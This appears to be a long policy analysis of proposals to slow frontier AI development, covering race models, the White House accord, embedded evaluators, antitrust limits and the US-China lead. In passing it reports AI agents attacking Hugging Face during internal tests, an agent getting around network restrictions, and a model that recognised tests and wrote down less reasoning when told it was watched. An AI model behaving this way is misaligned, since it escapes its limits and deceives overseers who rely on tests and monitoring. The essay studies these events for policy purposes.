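Displacement also depends on how many developers are near the frontier. Second Thoughts counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars needed for a cutting-edge model, and argues that three of them have little to show for it. A rule would therefore need to cover only a few companies to prevent most displacement in the near term. Over several years, cheaper compute and published methods would let more developers reach the same level.

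In his plan, Amodei tries to avoid the problem by asking rivals to slow down together. In September, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not promised to slow down alone.

Even a slowdown by one company can gain time. Suppose the leader would have built a dangerous model in January, and its closest rival, which is less careful, in July. If the leader stops and the rival gets no faster, the world gains six months. But the rival then builds the first dangerous model, and the leader has no equally strong model to help defend against it. Stopping therefore does more harm than good if the outcome depends mostly on the developer's care, but is worthwhile if everyone mainly needs time. This makes displacement a strong objection to a long slowdown by one company, but a weaker one to a slowdown shorter than the company's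 lead or to a rule that covers all its close rivals.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023, that the models were too weak to be worth studying, can also apply to slowing down now. If stronger models are better subjects for safety research, delaying them delays the research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study, and much of their theoretical work has had little relevance to today's systems.

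The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He divides safety work into two stages, one before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and one between its creation and its wide deployment. In the first stage, researchers can study only AGI's weaker predecessors. He expects a "safety windfall" once they have the real system: weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He concludes that under many assumptions developers should reach AGI quickly and pause before deploying it. In some of his scenarios, they should even speed up the first stage.

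But researchers still have much to learn from the models they already have, as the hurried investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* also notes that several people doubt whether alignment research needs larger models.

Stronger models can also be harder to study. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could recognise a test about half the time, so good behaviour in a test was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it.

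Another weakness of Bostrom's plan is that it depends on a developer being able to hold a finished system safely while researchers examine it. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased model during internal tests. If an AGI behaved the same way, postponing its deployment would not keep it contained.

The objection is still a good reason not to stop for decades while the systems that matter most don't yet exist. It is a much weaker argument against pacing, because researchers would keep getting new models and have longer to study each one.

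### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is about to escape human control. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be transformative but to take decades, because inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it all happen at different speeds.

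Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as crime, insurance and child protection. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to check. Epic, a health software company, sold a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

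In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes another reason for delay. A product such as a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its developers can learn from the failures, and many people don't want to be the test subjects.

The figures support their account of adoption. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that put the share at 5.7% a year later. It also cites a Stanford University report in which 88% of organisations said they used AI somewhere, but agent use was below 10% in almost every part of the business.

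Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience also has an advantage over a slowdown because measures such as better computer security help against an attack no matter who built the model.

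The events of 2026 fit some parts of this view better than others. The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, and METR's estimate of a faster pace at Anthropic is uncertain. But the agents attacked Hugging Face before their developer had released most of them, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. AI companies also adopt their own tools quickly. By May, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged, while agents were still rare in most businesses. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside these companies, where the normal obstacles to adoption are weakest.

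Resilience may also take too long to build in some areas. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives the example of engineered viruses, which an attacker could use before anyone had developed or distributed protective equipment. Fist and Khan are unsure whether a slowdown will be necessary, but they want the United States to take steps now that would do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated.

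The argument that AI is a normal technology is strongest against a ban on superintelligence, which assumes a danger that Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect. It is weaker against embedded evaluators, who would help reduce uncertainty, as Narayanan and Kapoor want. The National argues that slow adoption also means businesses would lose little from a slowdown, because most have barely begun to use the models they have.

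### The cost of delay

The more serious harm from delay is the loss of lives. About 60 million people die each year. If a future AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill the entire world population of roughly 8.3 billion, so each percentage point of extinction risk equals 83 million deaths on average. A one-year delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it causes, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points (60 ÷ 83).

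Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept the delay if it would bring the risk below about 9.3%. But someone who puts the risk below 0.7% should reject the delay on these grounds, because even eliminating the risk would not reduce it enough. People such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who think the dangers are overblown, could therefore accept the arithmetic and still oppose a slowdown.

The calculation favors speed by assuming that AI would prevent every death at once. That is unlikely, because new treatments need trials and then take years to reach most of the world. If AI prevented a third of deaths, the delay would need to cut the risk by only about 0.24 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out people not yet born. Bostrom showed in 2003 that anyone who gives future generations full weight could in theory accept a very long delay for a small reduction in risk.

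Other assumptions in the calculation favour delay. It assumes that a slowdown reduces the risk, which the objections about stored-up progress and displacement dispute. It also leaves out other dangers that might continue or grow during the delay, such as a war or a pandemic that AI could have helped to prevent.

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, because medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On these assumptions, building it immediately gives people more expected years of life than never building it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

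That figure is of little use for judging a slowdown, because it compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom compares different dates for building it, some delay is often best. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress, because very fast research needs only a short wait and very slow research achieves little even with a long one. Old or seriously ill people have reason to want superintelligence sooner than young, healthy people do.

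Bostrom probably overstates the harm of short delays. His model gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. Only about 1 in 140 people actually die each year, because deaths are concentrated in old age, and this lower rate is more appropriate for a delay of a year or two. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom also said he would not argue that it is correct to consider only existing people.

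Economic growth is a weaker reason to accept the risk. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, the economist Charles Jones imagines someone deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people become richer. If it loses value quickly, more growth is not worth much risk of extinction. People could reasonably accept a much higher risk if AI also reduced death rates, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra income.

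Rodriguez points out that even if companies built nothing stronger, people could keep using existing models and finding new applications for them. Gan estimates that if a laboratory used its spare compute for safety research and reached each level of capability up to a year late, customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. Nearly all of that loss would come early, and customers would receive nothing in the first two years. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%. Those percentages are an illustration rather than a forecast, because they depend on the AI Futures Project's very high estimate of the danger.

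On this evidence, the harm from delaying AI's benefits is a weak objection to a slowdown of a year or two, at least for anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is several per cent and that developers can reduce it. It is a much stronger objection to a long ban. At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during a 30-year delay. If AI could have saved them all, the ban would need to cut the chance of extinction by about 22 percentage points to save more existing lives than the delay would lose.

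### Is a modest slowdown enough?

Scher and colleagues would still choose the long ban. They say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that governments take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. They also believe that nobody knows how to align superintelligence and that learning how could take decades, so an extra year or two would only postpone the disaster. Their proposed agreement would ban the largest training runs and restrict some AI research, because algorithms would otherwise keep improving.

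Other critics point out that the actual steps are small. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* lists those that accompanied Amodei's November essay. Anthropic is postponing its next pretraining run and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. It also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. If capabilities double every four months, 14 days is about a ninth of the doubling time. The AI Futures Project's example of a similar rule uses a nine-month delay. Anthropic's steps so far fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

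Politics may also be too slow. Early in 2026, Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticised Amodei's preference for starting with transparency rules and adding stricter ones later. California's transparency law, SB 53, passed almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT, but he expected powerful AI within one or two years.

In Gan's model, the disagreement over timing depends on how productive safety research is. In his scenario, a regulator wants to keep the chance of catastrophe to roughly 1% a month, and a rival will overtake the laboratory if it finishes more than 12 months late. The original schedule was 18 months, so the laboratory has 30 in total. To stay within the regulator's limit, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger nearly six times. If the laboratory devotes all its compute to safety, each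 halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17, which leaves time to build the model. If safety research were half as productive, the same work would take about 34 months, and no schedule could meet both limits.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in this sense, and Gan chose his figure to match the AI Futures Project's judgements. If the true figure is much lower, a modest slowdown could increase the risk. Some of the risk comes simply from running a powerful model, and developers who spend longer at each level of capability are exposed to that risk for longer.

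Scher and colleagues think there is already enough reason to stop, but Amodei still believes developers can make AI safe. Embedded evaluators could help settle the disagreement by measuring how much safer each round of research makes the next model, provided companies agree in advance to wait longer if the results are poor.

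## Can AI companies slow themselves down?

Any AI company can slow its own work. The executives who want a slowdown mostly argue that a company acting alone would fall behind competitors without making the world much safer, so they ask for limits that bind their rivals too. Critics answer that such limits would benefit the companies asking for them, and that executives who really feared their own product would stop without waiting for anyone else.

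### Why one company may not slow alone

Axios compared the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by competing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. Investors make holding back harder. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company that has promised to buy so much compute needs new models to pay for it. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it told investors in its prospectus that a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases was essential to staying at the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

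Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the dilemma by extending his model of a single laboratory to three equal competitors racing through the same period towards AI that surpasses top human experts. Each laboratory devotes 5% of its compute to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. If all three devote 50% of their compute to capability research, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. These are again the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures.

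Each laboratory tries to maximise its expected payoff, which in simplified form is:

chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (value of its business + prize × chance of winning the prize)

A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three businesses. The laboratories compete for commercial leadership, which Gan assumes accounts for half of the industry's value. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins leadership 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

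Suppose one laboratory considers taking a month longer. The wait costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff, because later income is worth less. Its chance of winning the prize also falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, a relative drop of 5%. The prize is half of what the laboratory expects to gain, so this costs it another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. In return, the laboratory reduces only the third of the danger that comes from its own work. It will accept the delay only if the same delay by all three would reduce the total danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (Danger here means the monthly risks added together. A total of 12% corresponds to about an 11% chance of catastrophe.)

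If all three laboratories wait together, their chances of winning stay the same and the danger falls at each of them. Each loses only 0.25% by waiting the month, so they should accept the delay if it reduces the total danger by that much. Competing laboratories will therefore refuse many delays that would leave them all better off.

Gan then calculates what happens if one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all three together. At that pace, a laboratory does almost no capability research and takes 69 months to finish.

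| What the laboratories do | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One cuts back to 10% | 10%; its rivals 46% | 68% |
| One adopts the coordinated pace | 0.06%; its rivals 35% | 57% |
| All follow a common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| All adopt the coordinated pace | 0.06% | 6% |

The two rivals slow down somewhat when the third laboratory nearly stops, which fits Gan's more general finding that laboratories race less when they have fewer competitors. But the third laboratory's restraint achieves only 27% of what a common rule would. A promise by all three to go slowly would not last, because each could gain by speeding up again.

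These results support Amodei's claim that the industry needs common limits, but they also weaken a laboratory's excuse for not acting alone. In the model, one laboratory that gives up almost all of its capability research cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, even without counting any benefit from setting an example. Cutting that research to 10% achieves much less.

The model can't show how strongly commercial rivalry drives real companies. Gan assumed that companies spend 50% of their compute on capability research, then adjusted the importance of arriving early until the companies in the model chose that share. The results also depend on how dangerous the race is. If its chance of catastrophe is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the commercial prize explains less of the difference. If the chance is below about 12%, Gan can't make the model fit the assumed pace.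 He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these don't assume a full-speed race.

The laboratories in Gan's model care only about their own payoff, whereas real executives may also care about everyone else. He approximates this by making each laboratory count all the danger its own research adds, instead of a third of it. All three then cut capability research to 3.1% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. Concern for others could therefore reduce the risk a great deal, but only if every competitor shared it.

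### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to ensure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a board committee oversees the results.

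The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), leaves open whether "to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

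Gan does not expect the accord to slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. A laboratory that passes every audit still gains as much by arriving first. Audits might push companies to do more safety work, but in his model companies then speed up, because safer research gives them less reason to hold back. When the laboratories all raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but would fall to 4% if the laboratories also followed a common rule on speed.

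That example probably exaggerates the response because it leaves no compute for customers. Gan's laboratories earn nothing from customers during the race, but a real company would keep serving them. Gan also does not try to measure how well the audits would work. The promise to stop models from hacking addresses the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and a company could keep that promise without slowing down. The accord may therefore make each model safer, but it gives developers no extra time.

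### Embedded evaluators

If AI companies agree to a common speed limit, their compliance has to be checked, because a company that secretly breaks the limit can improve its chance of winning the race. Amodei calls embedding evaluators in the companies the key step for verifying any commitment to pace development, and compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

In October Anthropic gave this kind of access to six METR employees. They have company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information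 in narrow categories they agreed on beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

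METR's November study was an early test of the arrangement. METR was able to publish its finding that progress had sped up, which was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic cut some of the evidence, so outsiders had to take much of the analysis on trust.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that invited inspectors can stay independent. Bank supervisors have influence because the government places them in banks and can impose heavy fines. An AI evaluator without that backing works beside employees who may earn several times as much, and Karpf expects the evaluator will eventually apply to join them. Matching the staff's pay would mean taking money from people with a large stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. The number of inspectors is also a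 problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicts that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

Amodei's November proposal would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators. That answers part of Karpf's objection, but it would still matter who pays the evaluators and where they work next. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, issue warnings or publish, but can't halt a model. For now, METR can make it harder for Anthropic to hide a broken promise, but only if the promise was specific enough to check.

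### Agreements between competitors

Companies could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, partly because companies that agree to produce less or delay new products can keep prices high. The law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down by itself, so Sacks was right that nobody needs permission to do that, but his answer leaves out the legal risk of doing it together.

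*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four ways to organise a halt when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model:

- Developers pause voluntarily under public pressure.
- Developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions.
- A single auditor tests the models of several developers, who all pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

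The antitrust problem should be greatest in the second and third versions, where competitors agree among themselves to stop, and smaller in the fourth, where the law would require them to.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an antitrust investigation may discourage even cooperation that clearly benefits the public. It looks for ways to allow joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources while keeping the core principles of competition law. An agreed pause is more difficult. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause in June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

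Some forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and technical standards instead of automatically condemning them. Under that approach, companies should find it easier to agree on how to test a model than on when to release it. Even the White House accord may cause difficulty, because its signers promised to meet regularly to set standards.

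A broad exemption would be risky too, because executives who meet to discuss the speed of research could also discuss prices. Gan says his model does not prove that an exemption would be harmless. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said companies should police themselves without forming a cartel. It would be safer for the government to set the limit, and Amodei moved in that direction in November.

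### Amodei's five principles

Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the law he wants for frontier developers, which would exempt smaller companies:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. They also report serious incidents.
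2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
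5. Regulators can stop a company from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability until its safety measures have improved to match.

Amodei prefers the fifth rule to a cap on compute, but he has not proposed thresholds. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

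The waiting period is the most specific of the five. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement and give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares it to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running out of control. Even if AI could build its successor in a day, a 60-day wait would limit the cycle to about six rounds a year, and a 90-day wait to about four.

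Researchers could keep using older models during the wait, so the rule would not stop capability research. They could also use the new model for safety work immediately. That exemption is sensible but hard to police, because some research improves both safety and capabilities. A developer might also avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps, none large enough to trigger the rule. The law would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate.

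A compulsory wait would still address part of the problem in Gan's model. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but this rule would make those rivals wait too whenever they made a similar advance. The rule would not limit how much compute companies use for research, so they could still race between waits.

Critics in Congress want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

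### What the companies have done

OpenAI paused training or withheld a model several times in 2026. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause training, and that developers might have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden". In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning intended for products. After another agent got around network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI gave up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

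These decisions show that a company can stop in the middle of a race, but they mostly followed failures that OpenAI had already seen. Pacing is supposed to leave time to find problems before they cause harm. OpenAI also kept advancing. By the end of November, Diario TI was reporting that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a high rating for self-improvement.

In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would not pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits Gan's prediction that a company will abandon a promise to go slowly when its rivals have made no such promise.

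Nine months later, Anthropic did delay a model, moving the start of pretraining from November to January. It will wait longer if its security and safety work is not ready. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and the teams that run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

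Six weeks is a meaningful sacrifice if American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says. The 14-day wait is much weaker, because it would still allow up to 26 rounds of self-improvement a year. Amodei admits this is far less than he wants the law to require. He also presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, so the company could drop them without breaking a promise.

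The companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it restricted Mythos to approved organisations. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, even though Hassabis had supported the call for pacing. Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

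Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Her answer is consistent with Amodei's definition, and a company may have finished most of the work on a model months before releasing it. But a pacing policy should eventually make capabilities grow more slowly, and nobody has shown that this is happening. METR, which made the latest measurement, found the opposite at Anthropic.

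### Whose interests would the rules serve?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, especially to keep out new competitors. AI safety rules could work this way. Risk assessments, licensed tests and resident inspectors cost a large company little compared with its revenue, but they could keep a small one from reaching the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made this argument against the November essay. He also complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would have the power to stop AI development.

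Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His best evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, which raised $81.3 billion on 19 November. Karpf also says that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which already follows the testing and auditing practices it wants the government to impose. He expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. Scientific American had noticed a similar difficulty in June, when Anthropic called for ways to slow AI development while being one of the leading developers.

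Other critics are less generous. Trump called the alarm "a hoax", which would make commercial advantage the obvious reason for raising it. Sacks said that if Amodei truly believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. One critic on X accused the company of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting the delay as "heroic moral restraint". Commentators in China have made similar accusations.

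There is a partial answer to the accusation about the missed schedule. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus in late October that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. This explanation appeared before the sale of shares, and a company can face legal claims if its prospectus misleads investors. Anthropic therefore probably didn't invent it as a cover story for the November essay, but the disclosure doesn't prove that safety was the only reason for the delay.

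Anthropic's share price rose about 9% on the day of the essay, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little or that new laws would help the company. They may also have liked something else in the essay. Mynavi News reports that Amodei described Claude speeding up Anthropic's replacement of outside software with its own, and that shares in several software companies fell.

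Some of what Amodei asks for would hurt Anthropic. The waiting period restricts whichever company has just built a much stronger model, so it would burden the leading company most. A company looking only for protection would want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits, but Amodei rejects both in the November essay. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on these two points. The exemption for smaller companies also weakens the comparison with Stigler's theory, although a growing company would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

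Anthropic's lobbying makes the essay less convincing. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft bill by Anthropic, which came to light in October, was meant to override state laws. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI said the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its essays recommend. Anthropic is also accused of wanting heavy regulation to exclude its rivals. Both claims could be true, because an industry that captures its regulator could want high barriers for newcomers and light supervision for itself.

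Amodei's broader defence is that a successful company can improve the whole industry. He says he asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Altman's same-day promise to admit evaluators is a good example of one company following another. But the promise was fairly easy to make, since admitting evaluators doesn't require a company to give up its lead. No other company has matched Anthropic's six-week delay in the same way.

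A company's self-interest is also weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton and many others with no AI company to protect have asked for stricter limits than Amodei has. A business can also profit from a rule that the public needs. The charge of self-interest is most useful as a reason to have people outside the companies write the details of the law, and to judge companies by what they do when restraint costs them money.

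### Telling restraint from strategy

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company claiming to control its own speed should be able to show the name of the person who decides, a date, a number that someone else can check, and a stop that the company has either used or tested in front of independent observers. They would accept "we have not yet stopped anything" as an honest answer.

Anthropic's delay meets part of this standard, since the company has stopped and set a date for reviewing that decision. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves risk assessments before more powerful training runs, though Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person and not just a title. Anthropic has not given the number the standard calls for. It will start in January if it is satisfied with its progress on safety and security, but outsiders have no agreed way to measure that progress. METR could make the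 decision easier to judge by reporting what improved during the delay and whether its own staff thought the model was ready to train.

January will be a better test if a rival releases a stronger model first. If Anthropic then waits longer because its safety work is unfinished, it will have given up something valuable for caution. If it starts on time, outsiders will learn much less, because a careful company that had finished its work and a company that only wanted good publicity would both start on time.

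Past sacrifices are harder to assess. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, and Amodei says the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos models. But Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, and the estimate of the loss is its own. OpenAI's shelved release is somewhat stronger evidence, because the company had planned a date and gave it up when the model failed internal tests. That evidence would be stronger still if independent evaluators could confirm that a later version passed those tests.

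The new Congress, which convenes in January, will be another test. If Anthropic's lobbyists support a bill with the waiting period, strong state powers and full liability, even while Anthropic is ahead, Karpf's prediction will look wrong. If they ask for weaker supervision or for federal law to override the states, the draft bill will have reflected the company's aims better than the essay did.

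## Would an American slowdown hand the lead to China?

Congress could slow every American AI company, but it has no power over Chinese ones. Trump therefore thinks a slowdown would throw away an advantage. He believes the United States is ahead of China and must stay there, according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Earlier in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sacks has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice and warns about AI risk, quotes his remark in *China's AI runs on American chips* to dispute the conclusion.

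The objection assumes that China is close enough to catch up, that its developers would keep going at nearly full speed while American ones slowed down, and that coming second would be worse than the dangers of building AI too quickly. People can accept some of these assumptions without the others. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, but he still thinks the United States has room to slow down.

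### The lead as a budget

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes a warning from Amodei's September essay that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if democratic countries slow down by more than their lead. Amodei therefore wants to keep that lead "as large as possible", which would give companies more time to spend on safety.

He had described the same idea in early 2025 in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. A country two years ahead, he said, might spend six months of its lead making its own models safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, both would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going. He saw two ways to get further ahead, speeding up or holding China back with export controls, and he preferred the second because speeding up leaves less time for caution.

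In the same interview he said that opponents of AI legislation were "absolutely correct" to warn that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. So he and Trump share much of this objection, but they disagree about whether the United States can give up any of its lead.

A simple example shows how much time a lead can buy. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and drops to half speed, while the follower keeps its normal pace. The gap closes by half a month every month, so the follower catches up after 16 months. By then the leader has made eight months of progress instead of 16, which means it has gained eight months of delay. Other speeds give the following results:

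| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Months until the follower catches up | Months of delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 8 | 8 |
| Half | Full | 16 | 8 |
| Three-quarters | Full | 32 | 8 |
| Half | Three-quarters | 32 | 16 |
| Half | Half | Never | No limit |

The general rule, with speeds as fractions of the normal pace, is:

delay gained = lead × (1 − leader's speed) ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

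If the follower keeps full speed, the two brackets are equal and the delay is the same length as the lead. Slowing gently then gives no more delay than stopping, and only spreads the same eight months over a longer period. But if the follower drops to three-quarters speed, the same lead allows twice as much delay.

The example assumes that both countries progress at steady speeds. Recursive self-improvement could make that assumption wrong, because the first country to automate its research might quickly turn a small lead into a large one. The example also allows the leader to use up its whole lead, but Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead. His 2025 example used up only a quarter of the lead.

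By his own estimate, the United States has little lead to give up. In November he wrote that American laboratories were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. In September he had hoped to gain an extra year or two. If China kept going at full speed, the United States could delay for a year at most before losing its entire lead. A quarter of the lead would be six weeks to three months. Anthropic's postponement is at the lower end of that range, and it doesn't shorten the national lead at all if OpenAI or Google is ahead and keeps going.

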